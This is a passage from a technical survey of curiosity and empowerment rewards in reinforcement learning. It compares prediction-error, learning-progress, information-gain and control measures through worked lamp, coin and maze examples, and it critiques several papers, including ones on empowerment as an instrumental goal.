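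| Visit | Raw error, key | Raw error, coin | Learning progress, key | Learning progress, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for raw error presses the key first. On the second visit it has no reason to prefer the key or the coin. From the third visit on, the coin gives more reward, so the agent has no reason to return to the key, even though the model's error on the key is still 0.25. An agent rewarded for learning progress keeps pressing the key while there is still something to learn from it. If it had several keys, it would start with the one whose error fell fastest, so it would tend to learn easy things before hard ones.

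The zeros in the last column depend on how the agent measures progress. Suppose the model moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. After a head, the estimated probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the agent tests the updated model on the same toss, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which looks like progress of 0.05. A tail on the next toss lowers the estimate to 0.495 and looks like progress of 0.055. The agent could collect a reward of about 0.05 per toss forever without getting any better at predicting the coin. From the fifth visit on, this would be more than it earned from the key.

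The system Schmidhuber built in 1991 was less vulnerable to this problem than the plain formula. Its confidence network learned to predict the size of the world model's error in each situation, and the reward was the change in that prediction. For a coin, the confidence network soon predicts an average error of about 0.5. Individual tosses push this prediction slightly up or down, and over time the changes cancel out. He also described a version in which a network learns to predict how the model's output will change. Random results push the output in both directions equally often, so the expected change is close to zero.

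Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who developed a related method for robots, later objected that comparing a model just before and after a single experience makes the reward sensitive to chance. Schmidhuber replied that his 1991 system was designed for this case, because the changes caused by noise cancel out. The objection holds for a reward based on the plain difference, but not for a system that averages over many experiences.

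In the 1991 experiment, an agent explored a two-dimensional world with 100 states. Some of the world's reactions to the agent were random and others were fixed, and Schmidhuber measured the model's error only on the fixed ones. With the curiosity reward, this error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The paper does not compare this reward with one based on raw prediction error, so the results are stronger evidence for directed exploration than for this particular reward.

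### Compression progress

Later, Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the idea in terms of data compression. An agent that predicts most of its observations correctly needs to store only the exceptions. More generally, an event to which the model gave probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to record, which is also the measure of its surprise. A better model therefore gives a shorter record of the same past. The reward is the number of bits saved:

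r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h) − C(p_{t+1}, h).

Here h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, p_t and p_{t+1} are its compression programs before and after learning, and C is the number of bits each needs to reproduce h.

For example, an agent might have 1,000 readings from a lamp that is alternately on and off. Storing them one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the agent discovers the rule, it can replace them with a program of perhaps 30 bits and receive a reward of about 970 bits. The next thousand readings bring almost no reward, because the agent can already predict them. A thousand tosses of a fair coin bring no reward either, because they take about 1,000 bits to store however long the agent studies them. An agent in a dark room finds a very short description of its readings almost immediately, and then gets almost no further reward for staying.

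Both programs have to work on the same history. Otherwise the agent could earn a reward by moving from a complicated place to a simple one, where any model would do better. Testing on the whole history also discourages forgetting, because an update that improves today's predictions but worsens last week's saves fewer bits overall. The disadvantage is that every full test has to go through the whole history, which keeps growing. Schmidhuber suggests doing some of this work in occasional "sleep" phases, but his practical systems used only parts of the history.

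What counts as noise depends on the learner. A short program can produce the decimal digits of pi, but a predictor that looks only for statistical regularities in recent digits can do no better than guess. That predictor would find a screen of these digits as boring as static, while a learner that could search for programs might make a large discovery there. Defining interest relative to the learner is therefore an advantage over using a fixed definition. Schmidhuber mentions EURISKO, a discovery program by Douglas Lenat, whose hand-written measure of interest became less appropriate as the program built new concepts out of old ones.

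He took a different approach to the same goal between 1997 and 2002, with a system in which two modules bet against each other. Either module could propose an experiment, written as a small program, and predict its result. If the other module made a different prediction, the system ran the experiment and the loser gave the winner some of its reward. Neither module gains on average from a result that both can predict or from a fair coin toss, so to gain reward a module has to find something that it can predict and its opponent can't.

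Schmidhuber applies compression progress to many human activities. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that compresses many observations of falling objects, and Einstein's theory compresses some of what Newton's law left unexplained. Listeners prefer a song with a new pattern they can pick up to one they have just heard ten times or one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely strange. He gives similar accounts of jokes, paintings and learning to juggle. Examples are easy to find for a principle this flexible, and he accepts that his evidence is anecdotal. He proposes a test in which people rate their enjoyment as they learn to predict a sequence. If he is right, the ratings should be highest when people's predictions are improving fastest and fall once the predictions are perfect.

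The theory does not prove that a curious agent will do better at later tasks. Schmidhuber notes that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would find out for itself whether exploration is worthwhile. He argues that a real agent, with limited computing power and few outside rewards, should have curiosity built in from the start to save time. This assumes that a better explanation of the past helps to solve later problems. It often does, and in several of his experiments a curiosity reward helped the agent collect outside rewards sooner. But he says it is always possible to design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse. For instance, an agent might spend its life learning something learnable but useless, such as the arrangement of the pebbles on a beach.

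### Changing what the agent predicts

Testing on the whole history takes too much computation for an agent that sees through a camera, and the plain before-and-after difference is unreliable. Later researchers therefore looked for rewards that need little computation and are still unaffected by static. Two of the best known change what the agent has to predict.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, still uses raw prediction error but measures it in learned features instead of pixels. It trains one network to infer from two successive observations which action the agent took between them. This network condenses each observation into a list of numbers, called features. A second network predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the agent's reward is the error of this prediction. The features have to include things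 that help identify the action, such as the position of the agent's own arm, but they can leave out things that don't, such as leaves moving in the wind or a television that changes regardless of what the agent does.

Belikov describes features of this kind as an easy workaround for noise. *Curiosity-Critic* classes the module as a form of raw error, which means random events can still trap the agent. That criticism holds for noise the agent can trigger itself. If the agent has a remote control that switches the television to a random picture, the change on the screen shows that it pressed the button. Training therefore favours features that include the screen, and the agent can surprise itself with every press. The method can also discard too much. If a switch opens a door a minute later, the door doesn't help to identify the action the agent has just taken, so the features may leave it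 out.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses prediction error as a reward without requiring the agent to predict the future. A neural network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation, and the reward is the difference between the two outputs. This difference is small for observations that resemble those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. Because the first network always gives the same output for the same observation, training can in principle reduce the error to zero.

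The result measures unfamiliarity, much like a count of how often the agent has been somewhere. This removes one source of noise, since the agent gets no reward for an outcome that is unpredictable but familiar, such as a coin landing on heads. However, an agent watching static sees a new picture at every step. Even a screen of only 200 black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures, so the agent will not run out of new ones. The reward also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar places where the agent could learn something from those where it couldn't.

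### Measuring what the model does not know

Another approach tries to separate what the model has yet to learn from the randomness of the world. In 2019, Pathak and other colleagues published a method that trains several world models on the agent's experience and rewards the agent when the models disagree. Suppose three models have each been trained on a few tosses of a coin and estimate the probability of heads at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Because they disagree, the agent is rewarded for tossing the coin again. After many tosses, all three estimates are close to 0.5 and the reward nearly vanishes, even though each model's prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every toss.

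As *Curiosity-Critic* points out, the agent has to train and consult several models instead of one, which takes much more computation. The models may also agree because they share a weakness. For example, if none of them has any memory, they will all give a probability of 0.5 that a lamp will be on, even if it simply alternates between on and off. The agent would then lose interest in this simple pattern, as it would in random coin flips.

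Information gain measures ignorance more directly. The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about how the world works, and its reward is the amount by which an observation changes these probabilities. In 1995 Schmidhuber and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that appears in the bound on empowerment:

r_t = D_KL[p(θ | h, new observation) ‖ p(θ | h)],

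where θ stands for the hypotheses and h for the history so far. The average of this reward over the possible observations is the mutual information between the next observation and the hypotheses.

For example, an agent might think that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the first toss is a tail, the coin must be fair, and the agent gains 1 bit of information. If it is a head, the probability of two heads rises to ⅔, and the agent gains about 0.08 bits. The probability of a head is ¾, so the expected gain is about 0.31 bits.

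The agent's total uncertainty about the first toss is 0.81 bits. Belikov divides this kind of total into an irreducible part, here 0.50 bits, and the information gain, here 0.31 bits. Once a tail has shown that the coin is fair, the uncertainty about the next toss rises to 1 bit. All of it is irreducible, so the agent expects to learn nothing from another toss. An agent rewarded for raw surprise would be more attracted to the coin than before.

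How much reward an agent can get from gaining information depends on what its hypotheses are about. Belikov considers an agent that is rewarded for information about the current state of the world and throws a fair die. The agent gains about 2.58 bits from each throw by learning which face is up, so it can keep collecting reward forever. If it were rewarded only for information about how the die works, such as whether it is fair, the same throws would soon stop bringing any reward.

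A neural network has far too many possible settings for an agent to keep a probability for each, so VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses an approximation. The agent stores a bell curve for each weight in its world model rather than a single value, and the curve's width shows how uncertain the agent is about that weight. After a new observation, the agent adjusts the curves, and its reward is the divergence between the new curves and the old ones. After many coin tosses, another toss barely changes the curves, so the agent gets almost no reward for it.

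The quality of the reward now depends on the approximation. VIME treats the network's weights as independent, although they usually aren't. Many combinations of weights also give the same predictions, so the curves can move without the model learning anything useful. Even if the agent could calculate information gain exactly, it would get the same reward for learning a fact about pebbles as for learning a fact about food, if both reduced its uncertainty equally.

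### Subtracting the noise

*Curiosity-Critic* keeps a single world model and tries to estimate how much of each error is irreducible. Its derivation begins with a reward close to Schmidhuber's, in which the agent earns the improvement over everything it has visited so far:

r_t = Σ [e_i(θ_t) − e_i(θ_{t+1})], summed over all visits i up to t,

where e_i(θ) is the error of model θ on the transition that the agent saw on visit i. Calculating this directly would mean going back through the whole history after every step.

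The sum becomes simpler over a complete training run. Suppose the error on one transition is 1.0 when the agent visits it and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 after the next three updates. The improvements are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7. This is just the first error minus the last, because all the errors in between cancel. Over a run of T steps the total reward is therefore

Σ [e_i(θ_i) − e_i(θ_{T+1})], summed over all visits i.

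Each visit contributes its error at the time minus the error that remains at the end of training. The sum over visits is exact if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but it is only an upper limit if the discount factor is below 1.

The agent can't know its final error in advance, so *Curiosity-Critic* replaces it with the average error that a fully trained model would make on that transition:

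r(s, a) = e(s, a | θ_t) − b(s, a).

The baseline b is the irreducible noise, plus any error that this particular model could never learn to avoid. In the example with the key and the coin, b is 0 for the key and 0.5 for the coin. The agent would receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 from the key and nothing from the coin.

Both of the 1991 rewards are special cases of the formula with a cruder baseline b. If b is zero everywhere, as it would be in a world without randomness, the formula gives the raw prediction error. If b is the error that remains after one update, the formula gives plain learning progress. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module also has a baseline of zero, and differs only in how it measures the error.

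To estimate b, the agent trains a small network, the critic, alongside the world model. After each step, the world model learns from the new observation, and the agent measures the error that remains. The critic learns to predict this remaining error from the state and action, and the agent subtracts the critic's prediction from the original error to get its reward. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. If the critic underestimates the noise in some place, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps coming back, and the extra visits improve the estimate.

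Two weaknesses follow from these shortcuts. The derivation starts from the whole history, but the final formula contains only the current transition. If an update worsens the prediction of an earlier transition, the agent won't notice until it encounters that transition again. The critic also learns from the error left after one update instead of the final error. These errors differ greatly when the model can learn a pattern only slowly. If successive visits reduced the error from 1.00 to 0.99 and then to 0.98, an accurate critic would leave a reward of about 0.01, and the agent might abandon the pattern as noise.

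### A grid with a noisy half

*Curiosity-Critic* tests the reward on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half has a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the pictures in neighbouring cells are shifted copies of each other. Each cell in the right half shows a new random picture on every visit. The agent starts in the right half, next to the border, and moves one cell at a time. Its world model has to predict each cell's picture from the cell's row and column. In the right half, even the best possible model would have an average error of about 7.07.

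The agents had 35,000 steps and took a random step 30% of the time. The next table gives the final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and the share of late steps each agent spent among those cells. The visit-count agent earned a reward of 1/√N for a cell it had visited N times. One agent knew the true noise level of every cell, which a real agent would not know.

| Reward | Final error | Late steps in learnable half |
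|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error minus a neural critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus a separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Plain learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
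| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

The agent rewarded for raw prediction error had moved to the noisy half for good by step 15,000, and its model of the learnable half was no better than an untrained one. Random network distillation failed the same way when its input was the pictures, which were always new on the noisy side. When its input was the position, it worked like a visit count that could generalise between cells, and it did better than random moves. The neural critic was also the fastest, bringing the error below 3.0 by step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for random network distillation on the position and step 34,400 for plain learning progress. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true level after 400 steps, but this case was easy because all the noisy cells had the same level.

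The result for learning progress doesn't show that Schmidhuber's 1991 system would have lost to random moves. The test used the plain difference without a confidence network, and it changed all negative rewards to zero, so upward and downward fluctuations could not cancel out. Random moves were also unusually effective in this world. The agent started next to the border with no walls in the way, so it soon wandered into the learnable half, which would be much harder in a maze.

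Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the results either. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the visit-count agent's poor score to the time it wasted on noise, but that agent spent more of its late steps in learnable cells than the random agent did, and its error was still more than twice the random agent's. The agent with a separate estimate for each cell spent less than a third of its late steps in learnable cells, yet its score came close to the neural critic's. The order of visits may also matter, because the cells share one network and learning about one cell can disturb the predictions for another.

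The experiment leaves out the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, disagreement and VIME, so it can't show whether the critic would beat them. *Curiosity-Critic* compares only rewards that use a single world model of the same design, and it leaves larger simulations and video games for future work. The experiment also measures only how well the agents predict the pictures. The pictures don't affect where an agent can go or what it can do, so an agent could navigate the grid just as well without learning them.

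## The case that control and curiosity are one drive

Empowerment and curiosity seem to reward opposite things, even in simple choices where they should agree if they were one drive. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) describes a child with two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses its button, and the other flickers at random whatever the child does. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the toy with the button because it can control the light. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error prefers the flickering toy because it soon learns to predict the button toy perfectly.

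Supporters of the one-drive view reply that a toy can be unpredictable either because the agent doesn't yet know how it works or because the toy is random. Experience removes only the first kind of unpredictability. They see curiosity as an early stage of control, because an agent that has learned how a toy works can often use it to get the result it wants.

### Splitting uncertainty into three parts

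Let S′ be the next state, A the agent's action, and W the workings of the world that the agent does not yet know, such as the wiring behind a switch. The agent chooses A independently of W. The chain rule of information theory splits the total uncertainty about the next state by supposing that someone learns first the action and then the workings:

H(S′) = I(S′; A) + I(S′; W | A) + H(S′ | A, W).

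The first term is control, the number of bits the action provides about the outcome. The middle term is information gain, the number of bits the outcome of a given action provides about the workings. The last term is irreducible noise, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even for someone who knows both the action and the workings. The independence of A and W matters because otherwise the action would carry information about the workings, and the first term would mix knowledge with influence.

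Three lamps show the terms separately. In each case the agent presses "up" or "down" with equal probability.

- The known switch turns its lamp on for "up" and off for "down".
- The doubtful switch is just as reliable, but there is an even chance that its wiring is backwards, and the agent has not tried it yet.
- The random lamp comes on half the time whatever the agent presses, and the agent knows this.

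| Lamp | Control | Information gain | Noise | Expected surprise, given the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubtful switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each lamp has 1 bit of total uncertainty, because it is equally likely to end up on or off. With the doubtful switch, the agent can't predict the lamp's state from the press alone, so it has no control. Once the agent has pressed "up" and seen the lamp, it knows the wiring, and the bit that counted as information to gain now counts as control. The case for a single drive rests mainly on this exchange of ignorance for control.

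Neither raw prediction error nor one-step empowerment encourages the exchange. Prediction error, measured as surprise in the last column of the table, is the same for the doubtful switch and the random lamp. One-step empowerment is zero for both, so an agent that looks only one press ahead ignores the doubtful switch, although a single press would give it 1 bit of control. An agent that looks two presses ahead and can react to what it sees already has 1 bit of closed-loop empowerment, because it can use the first press to find out the wiring.

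The surprise in the last column is the sum of the information gain and the noise. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for Markov decision processes whose rules the agent doesn't fully know, in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026). They also ask whether an agent can recover the information gain from prediction errors alone. They use a sequence model that learns from the examples in its input without retraining, and compare its later predictions with and without a particular observation.

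In both lamp examples, the total saving equals the information gain. With the doubtful switch, the result of the first press raises the model's probability for the second result from ½ to 1, which saves 1 bit. It saves nothing on later presses, because the second press would have revealed the wiring anyway. With the random lamp, the saving is zero on every press.

It works because a press has the same effect whatever the lamp was doing before. When the effect of an action depends on the current state, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the information gain in every environment. One reason is that an observation can improve the next prediction without the agent learning any rules. Seeing where a ball is helps an agent predict where it will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows exactly how balls move.

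### One equation, two maximums

The equation holds for a particular way of choosing actions, or policy, whereas empowerment is the maximum over all policies. Belikov calls the control term for the agent's actual policy "on-policy empowerment".

The actions that give an agent the most control need not give it the most information. Suppose a panel has three buttons. One always turns a light red and another always turns it green. The agent has not tested the third, which always gives the same colour but is equally likely to be red or green. If the agent presses the untested button with probability w and splits its other presses evenly, its control is 1 − w bits and its expected information gain is w bits. To maximise empowerment, it would never press the untested button (w = 0), and to maximise information gain, it would always press it (w = 1). The two quantities always add up to 1 bit, so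 any increase in expected information gain from the next press reduces control by the same amount.

An obvious response is to reward the sum of control and information gain, I(S′; A, W), which is all of the uncertainty except the noise. Both switches then score 1 and the random lamp scores 0. Mantiuk and colleagues tested such a sum on a grid with ordinary floor, walls, ice on which the agent slipped at random, and lava that killed it. The agent started in a corner and had to get through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. Each agent had 10,000 steps, and the researchers ran each reward five times.

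The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but died often, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed where it started and never died. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it learned that it had no control there, and had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. The sum had a smaller advantage in a more complex agent that learned its world model from images. With empowerment alone, that agent explored its first room but did not get through the gap.

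These results count against the idea that the two objectives are interchangeable, since the agents that pursued them separately behaved in almost opposite ways. But the experiment put empowerment at a disadvantage. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, so over one step every ordinary cell offers the same three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, and the agent has no reason to travel to any of them. Unfamiliar cells score even lower, because the agent's model does not yet predict distinct results for different actions. The experiment may also have made curiosity look more reckless than it needs to be, because exact information gain would fade as the agent learned how often it slips.

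### Curiosity as a means to control

A designer still has to add the two rewards together. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which proposes building AI to empower people, argues that empowerment alone is enough. An untrained agent can't reliably reach states of high empowerment because it doesn't know what its actions do. It first has to learn how its own body works and then explore its surroundings. Better predictions generally allow better control, so an agent that seeks long-term influence has a reason to seek surprises at first and turn to control later, when it understands enough to use it. Cannell concludes that curiosity is a subgoal of empowerment. This resolves the contradiction because the agent seeks surprise and predictability at different times.

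Whether this follows from the formula depends on which kind of empowerment the agent wants. Potential empowerment counts everything the agent could do from a state, whether or not the agent knows how. In Cannell's cryptocurrency example, anyone could gain control of billions of dollars today by typing the right sequence of keystrokes. Channel capacity counts that sequence as available, although nobody could work out which keys to press. By this measure, a person who discovered the sequence would be no more empowered than before.

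Knowledge would still help the agent find places with high potential empowerment, but it would not itself be a form of empowerment. Cannell therefore suggests counting only the actions that the agent could feasibly work out, which requires the agent to have a realistic model of itself as a limited physical system. He acknowledges that curiosity probably follows automatically from empowerment only for an agent with such a model.

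Another problem is that an agent that explores as a means to an end has to expect that exploring will help, and an untrained world model gives it no reason to expect this. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that people and animals act out of curiosity long before they could know that it will empower them. Cannell replied that evolution had equipped them with approximations to empowerment. That may explain why curiosity exists, but it also makes curiosity a built-in reward. An engineer who copied evolution would still have to program curiosity separately, much as Schmidhuber recommended for agents with limited computing power.

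Some knowledge also never leads to control. For example, a lamp behind glass might be either always on or always off, with no switch. Before the agent looks, the lamp has the same three values as the doubtful switch: no control, 1 bit of information gain and no noise. After one look, all three values are zero. An agent that wants information has no reason to prefer the switch to the lamp, but one that wants control would ignore the lamp unless it was a clue to something else.

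*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) makes the same point about tests an agent could run on its world. The paper proposes a measure called representational empowerment, which treats changes to the agent's model as the inputs of a channel and, in one version, counts only their effects on achievable goals. It also describes the opposite mismatch, in which an agent may be able to reach many physical states but lack the one piece of understanding that a particular goal requires. Cannell's argument therefore supports curiosity about switches more than curiosity in general.

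### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed to explain the brain, also tries to derive exploration and control from one quantity. The agent has beliefs about hidden features of its situation and preferences about what happens to it. It chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. In the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, use, the expected free energy of the next step is

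G = E[ln P(s′ | s, b, a) − ln P(s′)] + E[−ln q(o | s′, h′)],

where s is the visible state, b the agent's belief, a the action, o the next observation and h′ the hidden features. P(s′) describes the states that the agent prefers. The first part of the formula is called risk, and it is high when the agent expects states that differ from the ones it prefers. The second part, ambiguity, is high when observations would be unreliable even if the agent knew its true situation. The agent therefore heads for preferred states and for places where it can find out what is going on. The formula has no separate term for empowerment.

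In *Active Inference*, Friston, Polani (one of the researchers who introduced empowerment) and others tested whether empowerment rises anyway. They used a small T-shaped maze in which one arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can enter either arm or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave, and it keeps getting whatever it found there.

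At the start, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. It has three actions, but either arm is equally likely to give cheese or a shock, so it can only control whether it enters an arm or visits the cue. If it enters an arm, its empowerment falls to zero, because every action then has the same result. If it visits the cue, it learns which arm has the cheese. Its three actions then have different, predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee that the cue will help it get the cheese. It visits the cue because it gains 1 bit of information there, and this raises its empowerment even though it isn't rewarded for empowerment.

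However, the agent likes cheese, so it next moves into the arm with the cheese, where its empowerment drops to zero. An agent that maximised only empowerment would instead keep visiting the cue forever.

The match between information and control also depends partly on how the researchers modeled the maze. In their model, both arms lead to a single hidden state that produces cheese or a shock at random, so the agent learns nothing by entering one. But an agent that found a shock in the left arm could infer that the cheese was on the right. If its hypotheses were about the location of the cheese, all three actions would give it 1 bit of information. Only the cue would raise its empowerment, because knowledge gained in an arm, like knowledge of the lamp behind glass, would give it no more control.

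The result also depends on the choice of observations. *Active Inference* notes that a standard software version of the maze has 24 observations, including the agent's position. Every action leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent explores. The paper suggests measuring empowerment and information gain only for observations that the agent has preferences about. This would keep an agent from studying details it has no preferences about, such as pebbles, but an agent without a task has few preferences to guide it.

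Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the behaviour of the two kinds of agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Agents lost energy at every step and could tell whether a source had food only by visiting it. The active-inference agent had no preference among states except to avoid running out of energy. It settled near one food source, and so did the empowerment agent.

This similarity may be superficial. The active-inference agent stayed in its corner because the corner offered both energy and reliable observations. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so it could not take into account the other food source, which was eight steps away. A longer horizon would have required too much computation. The active-inference agent also stayed in one place only when it nearly always took the action with the lowest expected free energy. When the researchers made its choices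 more random, it spread its visits over most of the grid and died sooner.

### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the bolder claim that an ideal reward-maximising agent called Self-AIXI also ends up maximising empowerment, and that curiosity is part of the same process. Self-AIXI is a later version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises reward. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and plans the actions with the highest expected reward, which no real computer could do. Self-AIXI replaces this exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour and, under suitable conditions, eventually does as well as AIXI.

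Variational empowerment is an estimate of the kind that Mohamed and Rezende introduced, a lower bound based on guessing the actions from their outcome. The main equation of the paper is

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D_KL(π* ‖ ζ), summed over the steps of the action sequence.

Here π* is the optimal policy and ζ is the mixture of policies that Self-AIXI uses to predict its own actions. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence between them falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi take this to mean that the agent maximises variational empowerment, and conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

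The second step does not follow. The divergence is the gap between the estimate and the true value, and closing the gap makes the estimate exact without raising the true value. Consider an agent in a sealed room with two buttons that do nothing. Its empowerment is zero. Suppose it presses each button half the time but always guesses afterwards that it pressed the left one with probability 0.9. The estimate is then

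½ log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ −0.74 bits.

As the agent's guesses improve, the estimate of variational empowerment rises to its maximum of zero and stays there, but the agent remains as powerless as before.

To show that the agent seeks influence, Hayashi and Takahashi would need a reason for the empowerment term itself to rise. Their reason is that maximising reward often requires states in which the agent can keep or expand its control. That may be true, but it is the familiar argument that influence is useful as a means, and the equation doesn't add to it. In some environments the best policy leads away from control, as with the agent that walks into a trap to eat cheese.

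The derivation has other problems. Empowerment compares the probability of some actions before and after an observer learns the outcome. The paper replaces the second probability with the probability that the optimal policy would choose those actions. For a single action, this makes the two probabilities the same, so the formula would give zero empowerment even for a perfect switch. The original Self-AIXI objective also has no divergence term. Hayashi and Takahashi add one with an adjustable weight, and it refers to an optimal policy that the agent doesn't know.

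The paper's account of curiosity has a similar gap. It expresses free energy as approximately the prediction error minus the variational empowerment, so an agent that minimises free energy makes its observations easier to predict. The agent can do that by learning, but also by avoiding anything unfamiliar, which a curious agent would not do. The paper is entirely theoretical, so no experiment shows which an actual agent would choose.

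### Plasticity and the limit on influence

*A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (2018) treats curiosity as a drive to increase the flow of information from the environment to the agent, and empowerment as the flow in the other direction. Abel, Bowling and colleagues define two such flows exactly in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) and prove that they compete.

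Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. An agent that plays the same sequence of actions whatever it sees has zero plasticity. They measure this influence with directed information, which Capdepuy used to handle feedback. For a particular agent in a particular environment, empowerment is I(A → O), the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is I(O → A). They also extend directed information to cover any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations. A researcher could then measure, for instance, how much an agent's observations in the morning affected its actions in the afternoon.

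Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The proof mostly consists of relabeling. An agent turns a history into an action, and an environment turns a history into an observation, so each can be treated as the other. In a two-player game of poker, each player is the other's environment, so Alice's influence on Bob's play is the same quantity as Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

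The other result sets a limit on the sum of the two. Over n steps,

I(A → O) + I(O → A) = I(A; O) ≤ n × min(log₂ |A|, log₂ |O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The equality is a conservation law from communication theory. All the information that the two sequences share must have flowed in one direction or the other, and the shared amount cannot exceed what either sequence could carry.

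Over ten presses of a lamp switch, for example, empowerment and plasticity can total at most 10 bits. An agent that randomly presses a switch whose effect is known has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. An agent that watches a lamp that turns on and off at random and copies it, pressing "up" whenever the lamp has just been on, has 9 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. It misses the tenth bit because it makes its first press before it has seen anything.

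Abel and colleagues illustrate the range between no control and full control with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, a coin toss decides whether the light is on and the lever has no effect, while at the other end the lever controls the light completely. As the mouse walks from the first end to the second, it gains control over the light but can learn less from it about the coin.

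The lamps show that plasticity is different from curiosity. If they were the same, no agent could have the maximum of both control and curiosity, which would be a serious objection to the one-drive view. The doubtful switch has fixed wiring, so its lamp always follows the same rule. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, yet an agent that tries this switch gains 1 bit of information. An agent that copies the random lamp has high plasticity but learns nothing.

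*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes an experiment with an agent whose only objective was plasticity. The agent chose a room where every action led to a random place over a room where it could move freely. In a smaller world with two states, the method produced an agent with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The agent that sought plasticity had no incentive to leave the random room, whereas one that sought information gain would eventually have no incentive to stay.

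The difference arises because the definition covers the agent's actions but not its knowledge. In a 2026 talk, according to Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Abel distinguished behavioural plasticity from cognitive plasticity, which is a change in the agent's beliefs or other internal parts. Cognitive plasticity is closer to curiosity. Abel and colleagues expect similar theorems to hold for it but leave the details to later work.

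Even for behavioural plasticity, the limit applies only when both measures cover the same actions and observations, so an agent can respond strongly to its surroundings for a while and then exert strong control. According to Hadi's account of the talk, an agent that explores effectively first uses its influence to make varied things happen, then changes its behaviour in response to what it saw. An agent far below the limit can also increase its empowerment and plasticity together.

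In the discussion after the talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested a way to get alternating phases from one reward. She said children seem to seek increases in empowerment, so they lose interest in a toy once they have mastered it. If empowerment includes only what the agent knows how to do, this reward correctly favors the lamp with the doubtful switch, which brings an increase of 1 bit. The known switch, the random lamp and the lamp behind glass bring no increase.

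If an agent is rewarded for every increase in empowerment but not penalized for decreases, it can collect reward forever by walking in and out of a corner. If decreases are penalized as much as increases are rewarded, the intermediate changes cancel, and without discounting the total reward is the agent's final empowerment minus its initial empowerment. The agent then aims for as much control as possible at the end, and learning is one way to get it.

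## The case that both are means to almost any goal

An agent that explores in order to gain control treats knowledge as a means. Control may also be a means. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes empowerment as useful for nearly every final goal. If so, a designer doesn't need to reward either objective, because an agent built to win at chess or run a laboratory would seek control and knowledge anyway to do its job better.

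This view also gives a reason to reward empowerment and curiosity deliberately. If the plans for most goals begin the same way, an agent with no goal yet can practise the shared part. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) describe empowerment as a way to quantify such intermediate goals. The proposal works only if most plans do share a beginning, and if rewarding empowerment or curiosity leads the agent to practise that part.

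### Drives that nobody programmed

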